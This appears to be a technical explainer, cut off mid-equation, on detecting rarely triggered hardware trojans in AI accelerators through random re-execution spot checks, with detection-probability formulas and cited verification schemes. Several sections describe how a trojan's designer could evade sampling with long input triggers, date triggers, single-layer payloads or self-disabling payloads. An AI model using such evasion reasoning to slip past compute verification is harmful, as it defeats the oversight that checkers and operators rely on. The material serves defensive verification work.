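# Random spot-check re-execution against rarely triggered hardware trojans

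## How hardware trojans and sampled re-execution work

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Anyone with access to the design or the factory can insert one, such as an engineer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or the manufacturer. One proposed safeguard for chips that train and run AI models is to check their work without opening them. The checking party reruns a random sample of a chip's computations on hardware it trusts and compares the results. Each rerun is a spot check. A trojan that rarely acts produces few wrong results, so a random sample may miss them all.

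### Trigger and payload

A trojan's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what it does once active. For example, the designer of a chip that multiplies large arrays of numbers could add a small comparator on the wires that carry eight neighbouring 16-bit numbers into the multipliers, and a switch on the wires that carry the result out. The switch almost always passes the correct product, but when the comparator finds that the eight numbers match one secret pattern, the switch reverses the product's sign. The secret pattern is the trigger and the sign reversal is the payload. A firing is one instance of the payload altering a computation.

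Eight 16-bit numbers can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations of values, so random tests will in practice never hit the trigger pattern. Ordinary work is also unlikely to hit it unless somebody supplies it. A trigger can also use a counter instead of inputs. On a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, a 56-bit cycle counter takes a little over two years to fill, longer than any plausible test before sale.

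Some payloads alter results and others leak data. Re-execution can catch only a payload that changes a recorded result, so a chip that multiplies correctly while leaking its inputs passes every comparison.

Checking the chip's work matters more because inspecting the chip is unreliable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique for verifying a chip during design and fabrication is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. The possible attacks include trojans made by changing the silicon's doping (the impurities that set its electrical behaviour), which nobody can patch once the chip is in service.

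### What an accelerator computes

AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. The network is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, set out the computation in a form that suits spot checks, because they built a system for them, AFTUNE. At training step $t$, layer $l$ takes an input $x_{l,t}$ and computes an output

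$$y_{l,t} = f_l(x_{l,t};\, \theta_{l,t}),$$

where $\theta_{l,t}$ stands for the layer's weights. Running this through all the layers is the forward pass. A loss function then measures how far the model's output is from the training data, and a backward pass works from the last layer to the first to find the gradient $\nabla\theta_{l,t}$, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. Finally the optimizer moves the weights. The simplest rule for this, plain gradient descent, is

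$$\theta_{l,t+1} = \theta_{l,t} - \eta\,\nabla\theta_{l,t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Optimizers such as AdamW also keep a state of their own, made of running averages over earlier gradients, and they update that state at every step along with the weights.

An inference request needs only the forward pass, with the weights held fixed. A language model repeats that pass for each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer.

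A trojan that fires during inference damages one answer, but one that fires during training alters the weights from which every later step starts. Re-running a later step from its recorded starting weights still reproduces the recorded result, because those weights already contain the error. Only re-running the computation in which the trojan fired shows a mismatch, so the spread of the error doesn't make the firing easier to find.

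### A spot check, step by step

1. Record. During normal operation the operator stores the inputs and results of every computation that might come up for checking. For inference that means the prompt, the model version, the random seed and the answer. For training it means checkpoints: saved weights, optimizer state, random seeds and position in the data. Storing every layer's values at every step would take too much space, so Jin and colleagues divide the run into blocks, for example four adjacent layers over three steps, and store only the values that cross a block's edges. Everything inside the block follows from those.
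2. Commit. The operator computes a cryptographic hash of each record and sends it to the checking party. A hash is a short fingerprint, and finding a different record with the same fingerprint is infeasible.
3. Draw. Only now does anyone generate the random numbers that select which records to check.
4. Restore. The operator supplies the selected records. The checking party confirms that they match their hashes and loads the saved state into trusted hardware.
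5. Re-run. The trusted hardware repeats the computation from that state.
6. Compare. The checking party sets the new result beside the recorded one and accepts differences up to a tolerance, since honest chips can round differently.
7. Investigate any difference larger than that.

A mismatch between the original result and the re-run is hard to interpret. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes a mismatch from a record that is missing or fails its hash, which counts as an outright failure by the operator. A mismatch can come from false information about how the computation ran, a technical fault, or a workload other than the declared one. The mismatch alone does not show whether someone tampered with the computation or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If a trojan is suspected,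 the natural follow-up is to run the same inputs on the original chip again. An error from a trojan with an input trigger should recur, while an error from a one-off fault should disappear. But an error from a trojan triggered by a date or a count would also disappear, so a clean repeat does not rule out a trojan.

Recording adds constant overhead, because the operator has to record everything in order to check anything. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a fine-tuning system of this design adds 11–36% to training time and stores 179–304 GB of data per 2,048 training samples for a model with 14 billion parameters. That overhead is large, but a cryptographic proof for each computation adds far more. Jin and colleagues cite a proof system that adds up to 15 minutes to the generation of a single token by a 13-billion-parameter model.

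### Why the commitment comes before the draw

An operator who knew the sample in advance could do the sampled work honestly and cheat on the rest, and one who learned it after the work but before committing could recompute the chosen records correctly and submit those. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying training, prevents both by randomly drawing the intervals to check only after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments. AFTUNE also keeps the randomness hidden until the audit.

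Drawing the sample after the steps are recorded matters even when the operator is honest and only the chip is suspect, because any sign of the selection that reaches the chip can become part of a trigger. For example, if the software switched on detailed logging only for the steps selected for checking, a designer who foresaw this could build a trojan that stays inactive whenever the logging instructions appear. Recording every step in the same way and drawing the sample afterwards removes that signal. The commitment then protects the records from a storage fault or an insider before the audit.

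The spot check's reliability also depends on where the record comes from. AFTUNE computes its hashes on the accelerator, which helps speed and is acceptable when the suspect is the cloud provider. If the suspect is the accelerator itself, a payload could corrupt the answer sent to the user but leave the stored copy correct, and the spot check would pass. The design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids this for traffic that leaves the data center, because separate devices on the cables hash the data that crosses them.

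### What "trusted" can mean

Trusted hardware here means hardware that the checking party believes does not carry the trojan under test. The term covers three different arrangements.

An attested enclave is a protected region of a processor that the machine's owner and its operating system cannot read or alter. The processor signs a measurement of the software inside, and a remote party can verify the signature. Jin and colleagues use enclaves on ordinary CPUs, which the large cloud companies already offer, because support on accelerators is inconsistent. These enclaves have less memory and run more slowly than accelerators. A large model does not fit, so the enclave loads one block at a time, and each block must fit in its memory. The checks are independent, so several enclaves can share them without taking time from the accelerators.

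Attestation checks the software but assumes that the processor running it is sound. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on enclaves out of scope. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less confident in that assumption, citing an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies. The main benefit of a CPU enclave against a trojan in the accelerator is probably that it runs on a different chip, as long as the same people did not tamper with both.

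When re-runs use separately sourced chips, trust in the check depends entirely on those chips being independent of the ones being checked. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same computation on devices from several suppliers so that a backdoor in one would make its results differ from the others. This works only if the backdoors are uncoordinated. The re-runs have the speed and memory of an accelerator, but the checker has to buy and maintain a second kind of hardware and accept larger rounding differences.

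Cankaya proposes a cheaper variant in which the fast chip need not be trustworthy. A small, simple device holds the claimed result, sends only the inputs to an off-the-shelf accelerator, and compares what comes back. The accelerator cannot copy the claimed result because it never receives it. This protects well against forgery but poorly against a shared trojan. If the accelerator is the same model as the original chip, the same inputs can fire the same trigger in both, and the identical wrong answers will pass the comparison. Cankaya does ask for independently sourced computers, and notes that SAFER PATH, an earlier architecture meant to tolerate suspected trojans, calls for physically diverse processors, although its prototype ran on 30 identical cores on a single chip.

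The two parties can also agree to trust a facility. In the "trusted clusters" of Baker and colleagues, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the party under inspection supervises their use and controls what information leaves. Such a cluster can hold full-size accelerators, so it avoids the memory limit of an enclave, but it requires a building, guards and negotiation.

### A cheating operator and a compromised chip

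Most of the literature on sampled re-execution addresses dishonest operators. Jin and colleagues assume a cloud provider that controls everything outside the enclave, fully understands the checking system, and may tamper with training or answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) considers a client who cannot tell whether the intended model produced an answer. In its scheme, the provider commits to a record of the computation and opens a few entries along randomly sampled paths from output back to input.

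An operator of this sort can cheat more if the sampling rate (the probability that a given computation is spot-checked) falls. It can also be deterred. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such an adversary holds back once the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain.

With a hardware trojan, by contrast, the operator is honest and wants to find the fault. The circuit has not changed since manufacture and cannot respond to a new sampling rate or a new kind of check, which helps the checker. But the designer may have expected checks and chosen a trigger so rare that any practical sample would miss it. An accomplice who knows the trigger can also adapt on the designer's behalf by choosing when to send the secret pattern in a prompt.

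Deterrence is also weaker. The designer is not the party under audit, may be hard to identify, and may have got what they wanted before anyone finds a mismatch. An operator saving money by serving a cheaper model has to do so on a large share of requests, while a single activation might be enough for a saboteur. A check that reliably limits the share of bad results can therefore still miss the one that mattered. Baker and colleagues explicitly accept this limit for backdoors in an operator's code, where the verifier need only ensure that they do not activate too often on the inputs in question.

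### Who proposes re-running, and for what

The main proposals come from work on international agreements about AI, where one state would have to confirm what another did with its chips. To check that a declared training run or deployment took place as described, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier re-run training between randomly chosen adjacent checkpoints, and inference on a random sample of prompts. Because a state might fabricate a record that reproduces well, they add further tests, such as proof that the initial weights were random. A state could also join records from different training runs into one. The only discrepancies would then be at the joins, and a random sample would probably miss them, so they propose a low-compute test on every segment. A random sample will probably also miss a trojan that fires only a few times.

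Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use re-running to account for how a data center's chips were used. If the data center can show that its chips spent most of their hours on declared, permitted work, too few hours remain for a forbidden training run. The re-running would take place in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They rate the method's feasibility as medium and estimate that it needs one to five years of development. Their main worry is that it requires access to code and model weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

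Cankaya argues that rival states do not need hardware they both trust, and recommends that the field strongly de-prioritize attempts to build it. His design places at least three small clusters inside the inspected data center. Each side trusts one cluster and a third party trusts another, and the clusters have different supply chains, hardware and software. All three receive the same inputs, and no finding leaves until their outputs agree. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as the fiber splitters that copy a signal to each party.

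The disagreement is mostly about how to keep secrets during the check. Cankaya's proposal still requires each side to trust its own computer, and in Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster the two sides already rely on different safeguards. The verifier relies on its own chips, and the inspected state relies on its control of the cluster's exits. Much of the disagreement doesn't apply to an honest operator who suspects its own accelerators, because the operator may see its own data. It needs one machine that it has good reason to think is free of the same trojan.

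Baker and colleagues come closest to this use when discussing network taps, devices that copy the data moving between chips. They suggest re-running a random sample of kernels, the small programs that an accelerator executes, to confirm that the chip's instructions work as documented. This tests the chip itself, though the purpose is still to interpret what the operator ran.

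## The detection probability of uniform random sampling

Suppose a data center answers a billion requests a day and the checker re-runs a random 1% of them, which is 10 million. A trojan that fires on ten requests that day has about a 90% chance of escaping detection. The formula for this probability depends on whether the checker decides separately whether to re-run each request or draws a fixed number from a finished list.

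### Sampling each computation independently

Let $r$ be the sampling rate, the probability that the checker re-runs a given computation. Let $d$ be the sensitivity, the probability that a spot check of a corrupted computation reports a mismatch. Let $k$ be the number of computations in which the trojan fires during the period, where one computation is the unit that the checker re-runs. If the checker re-runs whole training steps, a payload that flips a thousand products within one step adds only one to $k$.

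A firing leads to a detection only if the checker picks that computation and the comparison then shows the error. The probability of both is $rd$, so the firing escapes with probability $1 - rd$. All $k$ firings escape with probability $(1-rd)^k$, and the chance of at least one detection is

$$P = 1 - (1 - rd)^k.$$

When $rd$ is small this is close to $1 - e^{-rdk}$. Only the product of the three numbers matters then, so halving the sampling rate does the same damage as halving the number of firings. With $r$ = 1% and a perfect comparison ($d$ = 1), the formula gives:

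| Firings ($k$) | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

Total traffic doesn't appear in the formula. At a 1% sampling rate, 299 firings give a 95% chance of detection whether the data center handled a million requests or a billion. Traffic does affect the number of re-runs, since 1% of a million is 10,000 and 1% of a billion is 10 million. If the checker does a fixed number of re-runs instead, its sampling rate falls as traffic grows. If traffic rises from a billion to ten billion requests and the checker still re-runs 10 million, $r$ drops from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of catching at least one of the 299 firings drops from 95% to 26%.

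The formula also gives the sampling rate needed to detect a given trojan. For a 95% chance of detection with $d$ = 1, the checker must re-run 3% of the work if the trojan fires 100 times, 26% if it fires ten times, and 95% if it fires once. Jin and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing random sampling does best to concentrate the corruption in as few blocks as possible.

Catching a rarely triggered trojan takes far more than the handful of spot checks usually said to be enough, because that claim assumes more frequent cheating. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for verifying training runs, considers a scientist who fabricates 10% of a run's segments. Each draw misses with a probability of at most 0.9, and $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%, so 29 segments are enough for a 95% chance of detection. Re-running them takes one to four seconds. The number stays at 29 however long the run is, because the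 number of fabricated segments grows in proportion to its length. A trojan that fires ten times in a billion requests corrupts one request in 100 million, and a 95% chance of catching it would require re-running about 259 million of the billion requests.

### Drawing a fixed number of records

An auditor usually has a finished list of $N$ records and draws $n$ of them without repeats. Write $C(a, b)$ for the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. The sample misses every corrupted record only if all $n$ draws come from the $N-k$ sound ones, so with $d$ = 1

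$$P = 1 - \frac{C(N-k,\,n)}{C(N,\,n)} = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-n-i}{N-i}.$$

The product on the right comes from considering the corrupted records one at a time. The first lies outside the sample with probability $(N-n)/N$. If it does, the second lies outside with probability $(N-n-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before, so sampling without replacement is slightly more likely to catch a corrupted record than independent sampling at the rate $r = n/N$.

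For example, if an auditor re-runs 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step training run, the chance of detection is 1% with one corrupted step, 9.6% with 10 and 63.4% with 100. Sampling each step independently with probability 1% gives the same figures to within 0.02 percentage points. For a 95% chance of detection, the auditor would have to re-run 95,000 steps if one is corrupted, about 25,900 if 10 are, and about 2,950 if 100 are.

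In short runs the two formulas give slightly different results. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers fine-tuning runs of 200 steps, ten of which are audited. It gives the chance of picking at least one bad step as 5.00%, 22.83% and 40.85% when there are one, five and ten bad steps, while independent sampling at 5% would give 5.00%, 22.62% and 40.13%. For a 90% chance, the auditor needs to sample 180 of the 200 steps if one is bad, but only 41 if ten are.

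Xia and colleagues also simulated 630,000 audits, 500 in each of 1,260 settings. An exact formula was available for 1,134 of those settings, and in 1,118 of them its value fell inside the 95% interval around the simulated detection rate. This is good evidence that the arithmetic and the sampling code are right, but the simulator assigned which steps would fail, so the result is no evidence that a real check would detect a real error.

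The simulations complicate what $k$ counts, because one tampered step can make many steps fail if drawn. When the operator saves checkpoints only occasionally, an auditor who draws step 140 may have to start from the state saved at step 100 and repeat everything in between. An error at step 120 then shows up even though nobody drew step 120. In one simulated case, a single tampered step caused 47 of the 200 steps to fail if drawn, which raised the chance of detection with ten draws from 5% to about 94%. However, in the cost model of Xia and colleagues, with checkpoints 50 steps apart, ten draws required 205 steps of replay, slightly more than the whole run contains, because some steps are repeated more than once. Finding a trojan that corrupts one step therefore still takes a lot of computation, since the ten checks repeat most of the run.

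The detection probability also depends on the size of the sampled unit. Jin and colleagues calculate the chance of catching someone who modifies 10% of the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model at one step. With blocks of four layers, the change fits in one block, and sampling half of all blocks catches it half the time. With blocks of two layers, the change affects two blocks, and the chance rises to 75%. Smaller blocks help against a change spread over several layers but not against a payload that alters one multiplication, which corrupts one block at either size.

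Most schemes adjust $r$. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020) tried to raise $k$ instead in *GOAT*. A graphics chip computes the gradients for training, and an enclave on an ordinary processor re-verifies randomly chosen steps. They admit that an attacker could in theory succeed by altering a single unconstrained gradient update, which random checks would almost always miss. The enclave therefore clips every reported gradient to a narrow range before it updates the weights, so that no single step can move the model far and an attacker must corrupt many steps to plant a behaviour. If each step has a 1% chance of being corrupt, their formula requires the enclave to verify just under 700 steps for a 99.9% chance of detection.

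The same idea should work against a trojan in the graphics chip, since the clipping happens outside that chip. But it only constrains a payload designed to steer the model through its gradients, and there is nothing comparable to clip during inference.

### Assumptions behind the formulas

The firings must be independent of the draw, which is why the records are committed first, but they don't have to be random. The designer can know the sampling rate and the method of drawing and place the firings wherever seems best. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a scheme for verifying inference, proves a bound that holds even if the cheater knows the selection policy.

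The first formula also requires the checker to decide independently whether to re-run each computation. A simpler method in practice would be to pick one hour in every hundred at random and re-run everything in it. The average rate is still 1%, and the chance of detection is about the same if the firings are scattered over many hours. But if all 299 firings fall within one hour, the chance of detection is 1% instead of 95%, because the checker misses all of them unless it picks that hour. Testing one randomly chosen chip out of a hundred has the same weakness if only one chip carries the trojan.

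Both formulas assume that the checker is equally likely to sample every computation. A checker with some idea of where a trojan might act could sample unevenly, which would change the calculation.

Sensitivity is harder to handle. The exact formula above takes $d$ to be 1, and when it isn't, the auditor has to consider how many corrupted records the sample contains. *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for evaluating data in online marketplaces, does this for a check that is incomplete by design. After drawing a data point, the verifier examines only $s$ of the model's $L$ layers, so it catches a change to one layer's weights with probability at least $s/L$. In the notation used here, the chance of detection is

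$$P = \sum_{j} \frac{C(k,\,j)\;C(N-k,\,n-j)}{C(N,\,n)}\left[1-(1-d)^j\right],$$

where $j$ is the number of corrupted records among the $n$ drawn. The fraction is the probability of drawing exactly $j$ of them, and the bracket is the probability that at least one of the $j$ checks reports a mismatch. For large $N$ the result is close to $1-(1-rd)^k$ with $r = n/N$.

This assumes that each check of a payload has an independent probability $d$ of detecting it. That's reasonable when the verifier picks layers at random, but less so when $d$ is low because the payload's error is small enough to pass as ordinary rounding. A second check of the same payload will then probably pass too. Suppose $r$ is 1%, the trojan fires 299 times, and $d$ is 0.5. If each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting the payload, the overall chance of detection is 78%. If instead half of all possible payloads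 are always detectable and the other half never are, it's 47.5%, and more sampling can't raise it above 50%. An average sensitivity measured over many kinds of error could therefore overstate the chance of detecting the one trojan that is present.

The exact formula also applies to false alarms. *OVIG* uses it to calculate how often an audit rejects an honest run, replacing $k$ with the number of honest intervals that would fail the comparison. In the example of 100,000 steps, if rounding alone pushes 100 honest steps over the tolerance, re-running 1,000 steps gives a 63.4% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance of catching a trojan that corrupts 100 steps is the same, and re-running more steps raises both probabilities.

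### The wait until the first detection

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of requests fires the trojan, at a steady rate. With a perfect comparison, each request leads to a detection with probability $rq$, so the mean number of requests up to the first detection is

$$\frac{1}{rq}.$$

By the same reasoning, it takes six rolls of a die on average to get the first six. A sensitivity below 1 lengthens the average wait to $1/(rqd)$.

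If one request in a million triggers the trojan and the checker samples 1% of requests, the mean wait until detection is 100 million requests, or about two and a half hours at a billion requests a day. If one request in a billion triggers it, the mean wait is 100 billion requests, or 100 days at the same rate. In both cases the trojan fires 100 times on average, counting the firing that exposes it, because the mean number of firings is $1/r$ and doesn't depend on $q$. Half the time detection takes no more than 69 firings, but in about one case in twenty it takes 299 or more.

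So the sampling rate determines how much damage a persistent trojan does before detection, and the firing rate determines how long that takes. Ninety-nine undetected firings are probably tolerable if the payload makes answers slightly worse, but probably not if it leads a model to approve a fraudulent payment or leave a security hole in some code.

The calculation also assumes that the trojan keeps firing. A trojan that fires ten times and then stops, for instance because its trigger was a date, has a 90% chance of escaping detection at this sampling rate, however long the checks continue.

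Errors that persist in memory are easier to find because each round of sampling is another chance to catch them. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly samples the memory slots of a running language model. To find one corrupted slot among 1,024 with 99% confidence, it needs 148 rounds at 32 slots per round, or 19 rounds at 256. Both come to between 4,700 and 4,900 checks, so sampling more slots per round shortens the delay but barely changes the total. The total is high because the monitor draws with replacement and often checks the same slot twice. A trojan firing during a request leaves only one record. The checker can get another chance to catch it only by keeping old records and drawing from them again, which amounts to raising $r$.

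### What a clean record proves

Now suppose that the checker has made $n$ random checks and every one came back clean. If the true share of corrupted computations were $p$ and the comparison perfect, the probability of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest share that is still compatible with the clean record at the 95% level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

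Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine uses it to bound the risk of complications that have not yet been observed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications in $n$ operations that the true risk could still be as high as $3/n$, and recommended the approximation for $n$ above 30. At $n$ = 30 the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, and the gap shrinks as $n$ grows.

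In the data center with a billion requests a day, 10 million clean checks put the upper bound at three firings per 10 million requests, or about 300 firings a day. This matches the earlier result that 1% sampling has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 299 firings. With more firings than that, a clean day would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

A longer clean record lowers the upper bound on the firing rate but not on the number of firings. After 100 clean days the checker has a billion clean checks, and the bound on the rate has fallen to three per billion. But the period now covers 100 billion requests, so the record is still compatible with up to about 300 firings, which might all have happened on one afternoon. The bound on the number of firings is about $3/r$ however long the record is, so only a higher sampling rate $r$ lowers it. Re-running 10% of requests would reduce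 it to about 30.

If $d$ is below 1 and the checks are independent, the bound rises to $3/(nd)$, so if the comparison detected one corrupted result in ten, the bound would be 3,000 firings a day. If the comparison can never detect this payload, a clean record provides no evidence about it.

The bound means that 300 or more firings would have produced at least one mismatch at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that fewer than 300 firings took place. Working out a probability about the chip also requires an estimate of how likely a trojan was before the check. Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss this use of prior information for trials that record no events in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose a checker initially puts the probability that a chip carries a trojan that fires ten times a day at one in 1,000. One day without a mismatch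 at 1% sampling reduces this only to about 0.9 in 1,000. If the suspected trojan would fire 300 times a day, the same result reduces the probability to about one in 20,000.

The bound applies only to the period that the checks covered. Spot checks cannot detect a trojan whose trigger has not yet occurred, whatever the sampling rate.

### Sparse tampering in stored model files

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, reach the same conclusion about downloadable AI model files. Many users run a quantized model, whose weights someone has rounded to a few bits each so that it fits on a smaller computer. That person is often not the developer, and could change some weights along the way. A verifier who has the original weights can repeat the rounding and compare the results. Liu and Tsai ask whether repeating it for a random sample of the file would be enough.

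Divide the file into $N$ units, of which $m$ have been altered, and let the verifier check $n$. The chance of detection satisfies

$$1 - e^{-nm/N} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \frac{nm}{N}.$$

The upper limit holds because $nm/N$ is the average number of altered units in the sample, and the probability of finding at least one can't exceed the average number found. The lower limit follows from the exact formula, because after each draw that misses, the next is at least as likely to hit. For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier therefore needs at least $0.95\,N/m$ checks, and $3N/m$ are enough, so the number needed grows in proportion to $N/m$. Liu and Tsai trace the bound to work from 2007 on checking that a storage provider still holds a customer's data.

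Liu and Tsai give the example of a model with seven billion parameters, whose file has about 27 million units of 256 weights. If someone has altered 100 units, the verifier needs at least 260,000 checks, and 810,000 suffice, which is 3% of the file. Each check needs a chain of about 25 hashes to prove that the unit belongs to the committed file, and these chains total between 0.2 and 0.65 GB. The verifier must also authenticate the original weights behind each unit, which requires downloading all 14 GB because the developer signs only a single hash of the whole set. As the number of altered units, $m$, falls toward one, the required sample approaches the whole file. Liu and Tsai recommend repeating the entire conversion wherever it is reproducible.

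Their result concerns stored files, not chips, but the same mathematics applies if corrupted computations replace altered units. The recommendation is harder to apply to a data center. Someone can repeat a conversion once and publish the result for every later user to rely on, but a data center keeps receiving new requests, so re-running all of them doubles the computation for as long as the service operates.

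Hardware inspections scale the same way. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of an owner's AI chips for traces of a forbidden training run. A run the size of GPT-3's would occupy about ten modern chips for a year. To catch it with 90% probability within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine 243 chips a year if the owner has 1,000, and 24,300 if the owner has 100,000. Catching a run about 30 times larger would take only 771 inspections among the 100,000. Shavit can accept needing so many inspections for small runs because the rules he has in mind target the largest runs, which involve many chips, but a trojan's designer can keep the number of firings small.

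## Why triggers on rare inputs, single layers or set dates escape uniform sampling

A designer who wants a trojan to fire only a few times can trigger it on an input that ordinary work never produces, confine the damage to one layer of the network, or set it to fire on a chosen date. Re-running more of the work helps much more against some of these choices than others. Suppose for now that the comparison is perfect ($d$ = 1), so a checker who re-runs a corrupted computation always finds the error.

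### Rare inputs

An attacker may need only one wrong answer, for example in an AI model's security review of a single program. If an accomplice submits the program with the secret trigger pattern, the trojan fires once. The chance of catching it is $r$, the fraction of work re-run, so a 95% chance of catching it requires re-running 95% of the work.

The length of the pattern doesn't affect this, but it does determine how often the trojan fires by accident. The comparator in the earlier example looks for a secret pattern in neighbouring 16-bit numbers. Suppose it makes a billion comparisons a second on each of 10,000 chips, its inputs are uniformly random, and the checker re-runs 1% of the work.

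| Numbers compared | Pattern length | Time between accidental firings | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 bits | 28 seconds | 47 minutes |
| 4 | 64 bits | 21 days | almost 6 years |
| 8 | 128 bits | about 10¹⁸ years | never, in practice |

Adding a 16-bit number to the trigger pattern requires only a slightly larger comparator. If the values in a network were evenly random, each added number would make accidental firings 65,536 times rarer. In real networks, many values are close to zero and some combinations recur constantly, so the true rate for a given pattern could be much higher or lower. A careful designer would pick a long pattern that real work doesn't produce, so accidental firings mostly expose trojans with carelessly chosen patterns.

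Some attackers need ordinary traffic to set off the trojan, because they can't send inputs to the data center or because they want to damage every answer on some subject. The chance of detection grows each time the trojan fires. If 50 requests a day match the trigger, a checker who re-runs 1% of requests has about a 40% chance of catching one on the first day and a 95% chance within six days.

An unreliable payload also adds firings. One altered product often leaves the answer unchanged, because a network's output depends on a great many of them. If each firing achieves the attacker's aim with probability $s$, and the attacker keeps trying until one works, the checker catches at least one firing along the way with probability

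$$\frac{r}{r + s - rs}.$$

If an attacker keeps trying until the payload works, the chance that 1% sampling checks at least one of the attempts is 1% for a payload that always works, 9% for one that works one time in ten, and 50% for one that works one time in a hundred. However, an attacker who can buy the same chip and run a similar model on it can practise where nobody is checking, and use the trigger in the data center only once it works reliably.

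A small random sample can miss even fraud that covers many segments of a training run. In the tests of *SciCheck*, 22 fabricated runs passed, and in 21 of them none of the ten randomly drawn segments was fabricated. If a trojan fires only once, almost every audit will miss the affected segment.

### Single layers

A request passes through a network's layers in order. Suppose the operator has divided the layers into 20 blocks and recorded the numbers that pass from each block to the next. If a payload corrupts the output of block 7, blocks 8 to 20 process wrong inputs correctly. The final answer may be badly wrong, but a checker who re-runs each block from its recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output will find a mismatch only at block 7.

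Once a wrong word is in the answer, the chip correctly computes later words from the text so far. A check on those later words starts from the same recorded text, including the wrong word, so it also finds nothing wrong.

Jin and colleagues describe the recorded hashes as a chain in which each block's hashes are used to check its neighbours, leading back to the original weights and the user's inputs. This lets a small enclave check a large model one block at a time. As a side effect, if a corrupted block escapes the sample, its hashes become the reference for checking the blocks around it, and nobody can change them afterwards. Jin and colleagues count this as a strength because any further tampering would still show. But a trojan that fires once does no further tampering, and every other link in the chain is sound.

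Now give the checker enough computing power to re-run 5% of all blocks, and assume that every block costs the same to re-run. There are several ways to spend it:

- Re-run all 20 blocks of 5% of requests. The checker has a 5% chance of picking the affected request and then certainly finds the error, so the chance is 5%.
- Re-run one random block of every request. The checker certainly visits the affected request and has a 1 in 20 chance of picking block 7, which is again 5%.
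- Re-run five random blocks of 20% of requests. The chance is 20% × 25%, or 5%.

Re-running $m$ of the network's 20 blocks in a fraction $f$ of requests catches a single corrupted block with probability $f \times m/20$, which is the share of the computation that the checker repeats. Cutting the network into 100 blocks doesn't change the probability for the same amount of repeated computation, because re-running five of 100 blocks in every request repeats the same share as re-running one of 20.

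Scattered checks are more likely to catch the trojan when it corrupts several blocks of the same request, as it would if the payload, once triggered, stayed on until the answer was complete. A checker who re-runs whole requests gains nothing from the extra corrupted blocks, because a single draw decides whether all of them are checked. The table gives the chance of detection for a single affected request with the same 5% budget.

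| Corrupted blocks in the request | All blocks of 5% of requests | One random block of every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 100% |

If each corrupted block lies in a different request, re-running scattered blocks is as likely to detect the trojan as re-running whole requests. With ten affected requests and one corrupted block in each, the chance is 40% either way. So for the same amount of re-run computation, scattering the checks never lowers the chance of detection and sometimes raises it a great deal. The trojan's designer can avoid this increase by making the payload switch itself off after one use.

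Scattering the checks has drawbacks that this comparison leaves out. The operator has to record the values at every block's edge, and each check has fixed overhead, such as loading the block's weights into the enclave, so many small checks take longer than a few large ones that cover the same layers. A block-by-block check can also pass an error that is small enough to look like rounding at the edge of its block but later changes the answer. A checker who re-runs the whole request from the prompt would see the different answer.

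### Corrupted training steps

Training steps follow one another in the same way as layers, so a corrupted step hides in the same way as a corrupted block. Write $U_t$ for the whole computation of step $t$, including the data it uses, so that a sound chip produces $\theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t)$. If a trojan fires at step $s$ and adds an error $\delta$ to the weights, the recorded result is

$$\theta_{s+1} = U_s(\theta_s) + \delta.$$

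Every later step starts from these wrong weights and still passes a replay. A replay exposes $\delta$ only if it starts at or before step $s$ and runs past it. In a run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, one of the 1,000 segments contains the corrupted step. Re-running ten segments has a 1% chance of finding it, which is again the share of the computation repeated.

Whether the error still matters at the end of training depends on its direction. Under plain gradient descent, a small error $\Delta_t$ in the weights changes from step to step roughly as

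$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t,$$

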